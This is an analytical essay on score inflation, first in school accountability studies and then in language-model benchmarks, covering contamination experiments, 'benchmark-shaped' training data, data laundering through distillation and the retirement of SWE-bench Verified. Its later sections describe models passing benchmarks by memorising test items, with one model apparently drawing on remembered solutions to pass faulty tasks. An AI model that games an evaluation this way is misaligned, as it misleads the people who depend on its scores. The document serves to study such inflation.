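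The schemes also differed in who shared the reward. In a typical Kenyan school, about six teachers taught the grades that counted, and they won or lost the prize as a group. The Indian schools had only about three teachers each. In India, bonuses for individual teachers produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations after two years, while bonuses for whole schools produced only 0.15, close to Kenya's 0.14. So group rewards might explain why the Kenyan gain was small, but not why it did not appear on the charity's exam. The Kenyan scheme was also explicitly temporary, while Indian teachers heard that theirs would probably continue, which gave them more reason to care about what pupils would still know the following year.

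Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers checked for learning. In Kenya, they used an audit test with a sharply different format from the rewarded exam, while in India, they looked for gains on different questions within the rewarded test and in other subjects. If each team had used the other's method, the results might have looked more alike.

### What coaching does for one test-taker

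The SAT gives a rough idea of whether test preparation alone could produce gains of this size, because many American students pay for courses to prepare for it. Their raw gains overstate the benefit of the courses, since people usually do better the second time they take a test, with or without a course. If coached students gain 45 points and similar uncoached students gain 30, the course is responsible for only 15. The review that Phelps cites put the benefit of courses at no more than 0.16 standard deviations on either section. Glewwe and colleagues cite an older review, from 1983, for gains of 0.15 to 0.40 standard deviations from test preparation.

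The Kenyan gain of 0.14 is at the low end of these estimates, so preparation sessions could account for all of it. But the Indian gain in mathematics, 0.27, is also within the range, so the size of a gain is poor evidence of whether it came from coaching. The Indian results in unrewarded subjects are more informative.

IQ tests are an even clearer case of practice without general improvement. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term "general ability" for whatever causes this. When people retake an IQ test, their scores generally rise least on the parts that reflect general ability most strongly. A higher score after practice is therefore weak evidence that someone would do better on other mental tasks.

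School tests have a less demanding aim. A pupil can make real progress in mathematics without any change in her general ability. An IQ test could miss all of that progress, so it would be a bad audit test for a mathematics lesson.

### No Child Left Behind and the national test

No Child Left Behind took effect in every state in the 2002–03 school year, which left no unaffected state for comparison. But many states had already introduced similar systems in the 1990s, so the law changed much less for them. Dee and Jacob (2010) used this difference in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. They measured how far each state's scores on NAEP, the national test without stakes for schools, moved from their earlier trend after the law took effect.

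Suppose scores in states that were new to accountability end up 10 points above their old trend, while scores in states with older systems end up 3 points above theirs. The 3 points presumably come from things that affected the whole country, such as the economy, so the law's estimated effect is 7 points. The actual calculation also uses the number of years each state had gone without such a system.

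By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by an estimated 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. The estimates for eighth-grade mathematics (3.7 points, or 0.10 standard deviations) and fourth-grade reading (2.3 points) were both compatible with no effect, though there was better evidence that low-scoring pupils improved in eighth-grade mathematics. Dee and Jacob detected no effect on eighth-grade reading, for which they had fewer years of data.

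The result in fourth-grade mathematics contrasts with Jacob's earlier study, which found that Chicago's extra gains didn't appear on the state's test. Narrow teaching is an unlikely explanation for it. Scores rose in all five areas of mathematics that NAEP covers, from 0.16 standard deviations in measurement to 0.26 in algebra and in number. If schools had merely moved time from one topic to another, some areas should have suffered. Schools also didn't seem to neglect pupils far from the pass mark, since scores rose by about 9 points near the bottom of the range and 5 near the top. Science scores didn't change significantly, even though schools had less reason to teach science, and the data were precise enough to rule out a fall of much more than 0.1 standard deviations.

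Scores on the states' own tests may still have been inflated. If a state's own scores rose by 0.5 standard deviations while its NAEP scores rose by 0.23, pupils would have learned a good deal of mathematics, but more than half of the reported gain would be inflation. The gap between the two tests, which critics of the law tend to emphasise, is therefore compatible with the rise in NAEP scores, which its defenders tend to emphasise.

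The estimate assumes that, without the law, both groups of states would have kept to their earlier trends or departed from them by the same amount. Dee and Jacob found little sign that poverty, household income or several other characteristics had diverged between the groups. The assumption is weaker for reading, because fourth-grade scores had fallen and then risen before the law, so a straight trend line fitted them badly. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra money rather than from the pressure itself, because related research using the same method found that the law increased spending per pupil as well as the time teachers spent on tested subjects.

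### Texas pupils at 25

Even a perfect audit test measures only how well pupils do on tests. College degrees and adult earnings also depend on traits such as motivation and persistence, which schools may strengthen or damage. Teachers also can't coach pupils for these outcomes by drilling them in a test's format. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues linked the school records of nearly 890,000 Texas pupils who entered high school in the second half of the 1990s to records of their later education and pay.

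Texas rated high schools mainly by the share of tenth-graders who passed TAAS, its high-stakes test. The weakest result among the main ethnic and income groups determined the rating. To avoid a "Low-Performing" rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25 percent in 1995, and the requirement rose by 5 points a year to 50 percent in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and in danger the next even if its pupils were no different. Deming and colleagues used pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores to predict when each school was in danger, then compared year groups within the same school. They did the same for schools with a chance of the much higher "Recognized" rating, which required a pass rate of 70 percent at first and 80 percent later.

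Pupils who had already failed an eighth-grade exam were the most affected. The table shows how their results changed under each kind of pressure, compared with similar pupils in year groups that faced neither.

| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tenth-grade mathematics exam on time | Up 4.7 percentage points | No clear change |
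| Attended a four-year college | Up 1.9 percentage points | Down 1.8 percentage points |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | Up 1.3 percentage points | Down 0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | Up $298 | Down $748 |

Only about 10 percent of these pupils normally attended a four-year college, so a rise of 1.9 points is a large improvement. Their average earnings at 25 were about $14,000, so the gain in the first column is roughly 2 percent and the loss in the second roughly 5 percent. Pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams showed no clear change in college attendance or earnings under either kind of pressure.

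The schools close to "Recognized" seem to have raised their ratings by removing pupils from the calculation. Pupils in special education could take TAAS, but their scores didn't count towards the rating. In these schools, low-scoring pupils were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be newly placed in special education by tenth grade; the usual rate was about 2 percent.

This trick works best for a school that is small and already doing well. If 78 of 100 pupils pass and the school needs 80 percent, exempting three who would fail raises the pass rate to 80.4 percent (78 of 97). A school that needs 45 percent and has 85 of 212 pupils passing would have to exempt 24. The schools at risk of "Low-Performing" ratings were mostly large, with many struggling pupils, so they had little choice but to teach them.

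Pupils in special education also didn't have to pass TAAS to graduate. Low-scoring pupils in the schools close to a "Recognized" rating took fewer mathematics courses, though if anything slightly more of them finished high school. Their test scores hardly changed, so neither a second test nor the graduation rate would have revealed the harm that later showed up in their college attendance and earnings.

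The study compares stronger and weaker pressure within a state where every school already faced high stakes, so it can't show whether Texas pupils as a whole were better off than they would have been without the system. The results also depend somewhat on how the researchers predicted each school's risk. When they let the prediction change with each new year group, the benefits of avoiding "Low-Performing" were spread more evenly between weak and strong pupils, while the harm to college attendance near "Recognized" grew to 2.8 percentage points.

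Earnings are an imperfect measure of learning too. An employer may pay more for a degree even if its holder learned nothing useful, just as New York pupils benefited when graders inflated their exam scores. But in the Texas schools at risk of a "Low-Performing" rating, pupils took more mathematics, including courses well beyond the level of the tenth-grade exam. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for this coursework, the estimated effects on degrees and earnings fell almost to zero, as we would expect if the extra mathematics caused them. However, pupils who took more mathematics may also have become more ambitious in other ways.

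## Controlled training: what benchmark-shaped data does to a model

A researcher can copy a language model, train one copy further on practice material, and test both. The copies start with identical parameters, so apart from some randomness in training, any difference between their scores comes from the practice. The researcher also knows exactly what the practice material contained and can repeat the experiment with ten times as much of it. In schools, nobody can teach the same pupil twice, once with test preparation and once without, so the trials in Kenya and India compared large groups of schools, which still left a lot of uncertainty.

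The main drawback of controlled training is that pretraining a leading model is far too expensive to repeat for an experiment. Researchers usually pretrain very small models or fine-tune somewhat larger ones instead, and it is often unclear how well their results apply to the leading models.

### Learning a whole test by heart

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied the crudest kind of preparation, putting the test itself into the training data. They used MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the benchmark.

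Up to ten copies of the benchmark made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies the score jumped to the maximum. The benchmark is only about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training data.

The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, the other with new numbers and the same wording. Scores on both were practically zero, however many copies a model had been trained on. The whole gain was therefore inflation, which makes this an extreme case of the lesson on the 40 words. But models trained on no copies also scored practically zero, so none of the models had any mathematical ability to build on. A model that can already do some algebra might learn something from 5,000 worked solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that contamination could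 work differently in larger models.

They also measured how well the models predicted the text of the solutions. The usual measure is the *loss*, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As the computing power $C$ used for pretraining grows, the loss tends to follow a curve of the form

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $E$ is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below. Without any copies, the estimated floor was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7 percent for the right token. With 316 copies it was 0.0347, or about 97 percent. A single copy was enough to bring nearly all the models below the first floor, and on this basis the paper suggests that one copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of computing power. That shouldn't be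 taken literally. It assumes that a curve fitted to tiny models continues forever, but much larger models can solve competition problems they haven't memorised, which would be impossible if they were stuck at 2.7 percent per token.

Memorised answers fade if training continues on enough other text. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, all of it new. With more training, models that saw no copies of the benchmark got better at predicting its solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. For a model with 93 million parameters, 32 copies make up about 2.4 percent of the usual amount of text, but only 0.15 percent of 16 times that amount.

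*The Contamination Paradox* uses the same idea to explain why some researchers find that leaked questions have a huge effect and others find almost none. A model memorises a test if it has enough parameters and the test makes up a large enough share of its training data. Developers of leading models train them on far more text per parameter than Schaeffer and colleagues usually did, so a few copies of a test in the pretraining data may hardly matter. Copies in the fine-tuning data probably matter more, because little training follows to weaken their effect.

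MATH also comes with a separate set of training problems. Further training on these made models better at predicting the test's solutions if they had already trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but worse if they had trained on more. Even the contaminated models usually improved on new problems, because they were learning something general while forgetting the test answers.

Memorised solutions are also fragile. Developers usually let a model choose each token with some randomness, which they control with a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had read few copies, but cut the scores of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions suffered most. If a model has a 99 percent chance of staying on the memorised path at each token, it will finish a 100-token solution 37 percent of the time and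 a 400-token solution only 2 percent of the time. (The real pattern is more complicated, because a model can become surer of the path as it goes along.)

### The same problem in different words

Exact copies of test questions are easy to find and remove. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that look different from a test question but are similar enough that anyone who learns to solve them can also solve the question. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data for the model Olmo 3 contained a function that did the same job with different code.

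Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP and for 76 percent of the questions in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. Commonly used filters, which mostly look for matching strings, missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed less than 1 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

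The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems, because flattening a list is a standard exercise that a large collection of code would be expected to include. If the domain is "short, common Python tasks", a model that has practised all of them has mastered it, like an applicant who has learned all 10,000 words. The duplicates inflate the score only if people use it to judge how well the model writes programs it hasn't practised.

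To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies or reworded versions, and then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Where the researchers tried several kinds of rewording, it shows results for the kind that did best on the half used for training.

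| Benchmark and practice material | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR, reworded | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 (ARC-Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

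On MuSR, the model improved as much on the half of the questions it hadn't practised as on the half it had, so memory of particular questions can't explain the gain. The unpractised half works like the parallel form in the 1991 district study, on which pupils did about as well as on the official test. If a developer keeps half of a benchmark secret, equal scores on both halves are good evidence against leaked answers, but coaching would also produce equal scores.

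Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern on MuSR *shallow generalization*, because the gain spreads to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't spread to related benchmarks is weak, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing would give 24, so that test was probably too hard to detect a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval is the best match of the three because, like MBPP, it consists of short Python programming problems, and the reworded practice raised scores more on HumanEval than on MBPP itself.

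Another difficulty is that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the practice answers and included its reasoning. Olmo 3 may have learned a better way to work through a story from these answers, which would be real learning, though perhaps only about one kind of story.

The researchers also tested a more realistic amount of benchmark-like data. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated this with 500 of the examples replaced by reworded MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on MuSR questions scored 10 to 11 points higher than the others on questions that neither group had been trained on. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse. The rate used, four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples, was an estimate for MBPP, and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR.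 Questions for one benchmark also made up 5 percent of the training set, which is a large share. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what this much training on MuSR questions would do, but it doesn't establish that anyone's MuSR score is inflated.

### Practice that contains no test questions

The next step along the range is benchmark-shaped data, which developers can now make in any quantity by asking a model to write it. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026) compares the effects of training on such data and training on the test itself, at several model sizes.

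They use two sets of questions, the public benchmark and a held-out set that calls for the same level of ability. Let $B_0$ and $H_0$ be a model's accuracy on the two sets without the extra data, and $B_1$ and $H_1$ its accuracy with it. Their *Inflation Score* is the amount by which the gap grows:

$$(B_1 - H_1) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

Suppose a model scores 50 percent on the benchmark and 48 on the held-out set. With the extra data, it scores 70 and 55. The gap has grown from 2 points to 15, so the Inflation Score is 13. Subtracting the original gap is useful because the held-out set may simply be a little harder. But the Inflation Score would also be 13 if the benchmark score had risen to 63 and the held-out score hadn't moved. As in the example of the teacher with two tasks, it helps to check separately whether the held-out score rose.

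Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-shaped data can inflate scores as much as training on the test set. This is a serious problem for the usual rule that developers may train on anything except the test questions.

They also rewrote GSM8K, the benchmark of arithmetic word problems, as Factory-GSM. Each problem has a new setting but the same solution structure. A baker with 30 loaves might become a factory with 30 engines. Anyone who understood the first problem should be able to solve the second, but models trained on benchmark-shaped data did substantially worse on the new version. A new setting may be a bit harder for any model, as the horizontal layout was for pupils doing decimals, so the important comparison is with similar models that had no such practice. Still, we would expect this drop if the practice had taught the models to rely on how GSM8K problems usually look.

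Filters are poor at catching benchmark-shaped data, partly because their designers choose to allow it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) checks fine-tuning data against 30 benchmarks by searching for similar texts, then having a language model judge each match. The model counts a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a leaked method as contamination, but classes similarity of style alone as harmless. This check is much better than matching strings of text, but it would let through thousands of new word problems in the style of GSM8K.

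Methods that examine the finished model often have the same gap. The measure in *CleanScore* (2026) rises by 0.187 when researchers plant test questions in a model's training data, but stays near zero when the model is trained only on the benchmark's official training questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes recalculating a benchmark score with every leaked question marked wrong, which would not lower the score of a model trained only on lookalike questions.

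Thankaraj and colleagues found that comparing gradients detected narrow practice better than searching for similar texts, though imperfectly. A gradient is the change in a model's parameters that would make it do better on a given example. If a training example and a benchmark question call for similar changes to the parameters, the example is good preparation for the question even if the texts have little in common. The method requires access to the model's parameters and the suspected training data, which outsiders rarely have.

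An audit of 46 released models found similar patterns, but those models differ in many ways besides their preparation, so the controlled comparison is the stronger evidence. Ari Morcos, who co-wrote the paper, has a commercial interest in the subject. He explains in *Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* that he is the co-founder and chief executive of DatologyAI, which develops synthetic training data. The company might benefit from a warning about other people's synthetic data, but a finding that synthetic data can mislead buyers could also hurt its business.

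### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who introduced the term "training on the test task", studied 56 released models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Among models that had used the same amount of computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers chose that date because developers' reports had begun to mention training on the test task.

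They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant. Models trained with more computing power still did better, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply brought every model to the same level.

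This comparison has no matched pairs, so the researchers added an experiment that does. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model and compared the copies with the originals. The copies had a slightly larger advantage than the newer models did. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the advantage disappeared.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are multiple-choice benchmarks, but evaluators usually don't include the list of options in the prompt. They check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage in this format, but they scored much higher than the older ones when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the options from the prompt.

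Leaked answers would probably have helped in either format, so this points to familiarity with multiple-choice questions. Koretz would call that coaching. But the newer models' scores are not necessarily too high. An older model may have learned the answer and still fail to pick the right letter, which makes its score too low. Practice with the format then makes the score a better measure of what the model has learned. In either case, comparing the scores of older and newer models is misleading.

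The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models really were better at word problems, and the older ones caught up by learning the same thing. The result can't show that the newer models' advantage was fake, though it suggests that the advantage was easy to acquire.

It also doesn't mean that AI wasn't improving. The comparison holds computing power constant, so it leaves out progress that comes from using more of it. It also doesn't account for the cost of running a model. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after similar amounts of pretraining computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. The two main benchmarks were the leading ones from 2022 to 2024, and models have changed a great deal since.

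### Does equal preparation make rankings agree?

Giving the models equal preparation changed their ranking as well as their scores. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. Researchers can check whether the new rankings are better by seeing whether different benchmarks now agree.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's own training set before giving it the test. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks agreed, on average,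 on 76 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and 88 percent after it.

Unequal preparation seems to explain about half of the disagreements. But the rankings could agree after fine-tuning either because they all reflect something useful or because fine-tuning removes differences that matter to users, so agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, and accept that testing a model without further fine-tuning is still useful for judging how it will perform when deployed. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own invoices should care about potential, while someone who uses a chatbot without fine-tuning it should care more about the unadjusted score.

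The choice of preparation data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. When evaluators fine-tune models before comparing them, their choice of data could therefore decide which model scores highest.

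Their alternative uses no training set. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, using reinforcement learning, mainly to learn the format. Then it answers each of the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, without checking whether that answer is correct. For example, if the model answers 14 in six out of ten attempts at a question, training makes 14 more likely.

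Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. After the extra practice, the gap almost vanished. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were really gains in familiarity with the task.

This is plausible, but their practice is a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the original model may have caught up because some of the fine-tuned versions were produced by similar training. The experiment does show that a model can make up most of the 27 points while seeing at most one correct answer, so most of the ability was probably there already.

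One group of models, which had learned from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training, called distillation, can teach reasoning that goes beyond familiarity with the task. Distillation can also pass on knowledge of a particular benchmark. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji used it to get a tiny model to score as much as 75 percent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, without giving the model any real ability to reason. A lead that remains after equal preparation therefore still needs to be checked with an audit test.

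Wang and Heckel also tested models on diagnosing clinical cases. The original models did badly, but after the same kind of practice they were about as accurate as human doctors. The low scores on these cases had understated the models' ability because the format was unfamiliar to them.

### Choosing training data to match a benchmark

All these experiments add training data that looks like a test. A developer can also leave out the test format and choose ordinary text on the subjects the test covers. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models to see what happens when developers openly use benchmarks to choose pretraining data.

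The researchers measured how similar 10 million web documents were to examples from the training sets of various benchmarks. They then trained a simple program to predict these similarity scores for the rest of the web text, and usually kept the top 10 percent. The chosen documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions. In Koretz's terms, this is mostly reallocation, with little coaching.

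The researchers tried this with two groups of benchmarks, ten standard ones and 39 others. The table shows the results for models with 7 billion parameters. DCLM-Baseline is a widely used filter that selects text resembling good explanations and instructions.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average score on the 10 standard benchmarks | Average score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
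| Similar to the 10 standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Without any data selection, the average on the standard benchmarks was 63.3. Selecting text to match 39 other benchmarks raised it to 65.0, although the researchers did not use the standard benchmarks in the selection. This is the best evidence that choosing training data to match tests can improve a model beyond those tests. The advantage over DCLM-Baseline was tiny, but that filter's developers had also used benchmark results to refine it.

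Choosing training text to match the ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten and the worst on the other 39. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. The ten cover general knowledge, common sense and language, so even a fairly varied set of targets was too narrow to represent everything else.

The effect was much stronger with only one target. A model whose training text matched WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to, scored 27.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model whose text matched MMLU itself scored 53.0, but one whose text matched ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, still scored 48.1 because ARC-Easy and MMLU draw on similar knowledge.

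Every model in these comparisons read the same amount of text, so more of one kind meant less of another, as with subjects in a school timetable. This tradeoff seems to ease as models grow. The researchers estimate that a small training run does best with the top 3 percent of documents, while one with a thousand times the computing power does best with the top 30 percent. The second figure is partly a projection, because it applies to models larger than any they trained. If it holds, developers of leading models have less reason to select narrowly in pretraining, though they can still add benchmark-shaped data later.

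### What separates narrow gains from broad ones

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. When the Apple researchers chose training text to match five benchmarks, results on unseen tasks were no better than when they matched one, but results improved steadily as they added more benchmarks beyond five. Training on exact copies of half the MBPP questions helped mainly with those questions, while training on reworded versions also helped with the other half and with HumanEval. Ten thousand new word problems may add little variety if they all have the same length, style and type of answer.

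What the practice teaches also matters. If a model learns to handle multiple-choice questions, its scores will rise on every multiple-choice benchmark. The gain will look broad, but it is useless to someone who never asks the model such questions. Testing on a second benchmark in the same format won't reveal this. Gains from training on ordinary web text are more convincing in this respect, because that text looks nothing like the test.

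These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments that found narrow gains differ in almost every other way from those that found broad ones. The Apple researchers changed the subject matter of pretraining, while Spiesberger and colleagues used short rounds of fine-tuning on one type of question. A cleaner test would train two matched models on the same number of new problems covering the same mathematics, with the first model's problems all written in the style of GSM8K and the second's in many styles. If only the second model improved on Factory-GSM, variety of style would be the likely cause.

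Spiesberger and colleagues point out, as an objection to their own project, that developers may not need broad gains. A model trained on every common type of task will be useful for nearly everything people ask of it, even if each gain is narrow. This approach resembles Hanushek's question bank, and it could work well for invoices and short Python functions, because developers can collect plenty of examples. Unsolved research problems have no examples to practise on, so a benchmark score that depends on practice would be a poor guide to how the model will do on them.

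## Audits of released models: new questions, private sets and real work

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on a benchmark. The researchers who gave Test C to Test B's pupils in 1990 had a similar problem because they hadn't watched the previous four years of lessons. They used a second test instead, and auditors of AI models can do the same.

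### Fresh copies of old benchmarks

An early audit of this kind examined image-recognition models developed on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for nearly ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period, and had workers check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and the accuracy of AlexNet, a famous older model, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

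All that tuning seems like an obvious explanation. But later models had gone through more of it than earlier ones, so they should have lost more. They lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. On average, each extra percentage point on the old images went with 1.1 points on the new ones. (The comparison of losses depends on the scale. The best model's errors rose by 63 percent and AlexNet's by only 29 percent. The ranking is the same on either scale.)

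Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had originally.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how the new set could have ended up harder than the old one. Recht and colleagues had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of workers who agreed with the label, but they asked only about ten workers per photograph, which made the measure noisy. A photograph that eight of ten workers approve may really be one that only 60 percent of people would approve. If the pool of candidates is full of such photographs, many are selected by luck, and the new set is harder even though the votes match. With only five workers per photograph, the drop grew from 12 points to 14. Correcting for this bias accounted for most of the original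 drop, so a model can lose many points on new questions without having memorised any old ones.

The ImageNet results are reassuring about tuning, but those models had not trained on the test images, whereas language models may have trained on their test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for signs of such training on GSM8K. They paid people to write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems matched the old ones in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably not harder.

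The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points and still solved more than half of GSM1k. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

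Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had seen GSM8K too, but had also learned to do the arithmetic. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. If it can solve half of such problems without having memorised the answers, it will score 60 percent on the benchmark and 50 percent on new problems. If it can solve 95 percent, it will score 96 percent and 95 percent. The same amount of memorisation produces a gap of 10 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. A small gap is therefore good evidence that the score is about right for problems of this type, but poor evidence that the training data contained no benchmark problems.

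The third study went furthest in checking that its new questions were equivalent. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote a "retro-holdout" for part of it, which is a held-out set made after the benchmark's release. They required the new questions to pass four checks:

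- Models released before TruthfulQA had to do about equally well on both sets.
- A program trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one had to be unable to find the new one. They managed it 31 percent of the time, slightly less than by guessing.
- The questions in the new set had to be about as similar to one another in meaning as those in the old set.

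Of 20 newer models, some scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions than on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 lost 11 points. Haimes and colleagues say that only "evaluation gaming" can explain a significant gap. That claim is too strong, because the check on difficulty used three old and rather weak models, and the margin of error for two of them was 7 or 8 points. The check could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty, though probably not one of 16 points. "Gaming" also suggests intent, but a developer can train on TruthfulQA by accident.

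The researchers could copy only part of the benchmark, because its creators had built the rest from questions that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection.

All three copies deliberately kept the original format. Like the parallel form of Test B, they could reveal leaked questions but not coaching. To detect coaching, an auditor has to change the format or setting as well as the questions. Thankaraj and colleagues did this in a more recent audit of 46 released models and found signs of narrow practice.

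### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

Many newer benchmarks test models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a code editor. The best known of these was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real open-source project. The model gets the code as it was before a bug fix or new feature, along with a description of the bug or feature, and has to write the change. It passes if its code passes tests that it can't see.

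OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, often failed. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Some tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

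OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. If nobody could pass those except by luck or inside knowledge, an excellent programmer would score about 84 percent at most. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so better programming could raise it only a little.

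Inside knowledge seems to have helped at least one model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included a remark that a later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their published solutions. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of one fix after seeing only the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed parts of them, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases.

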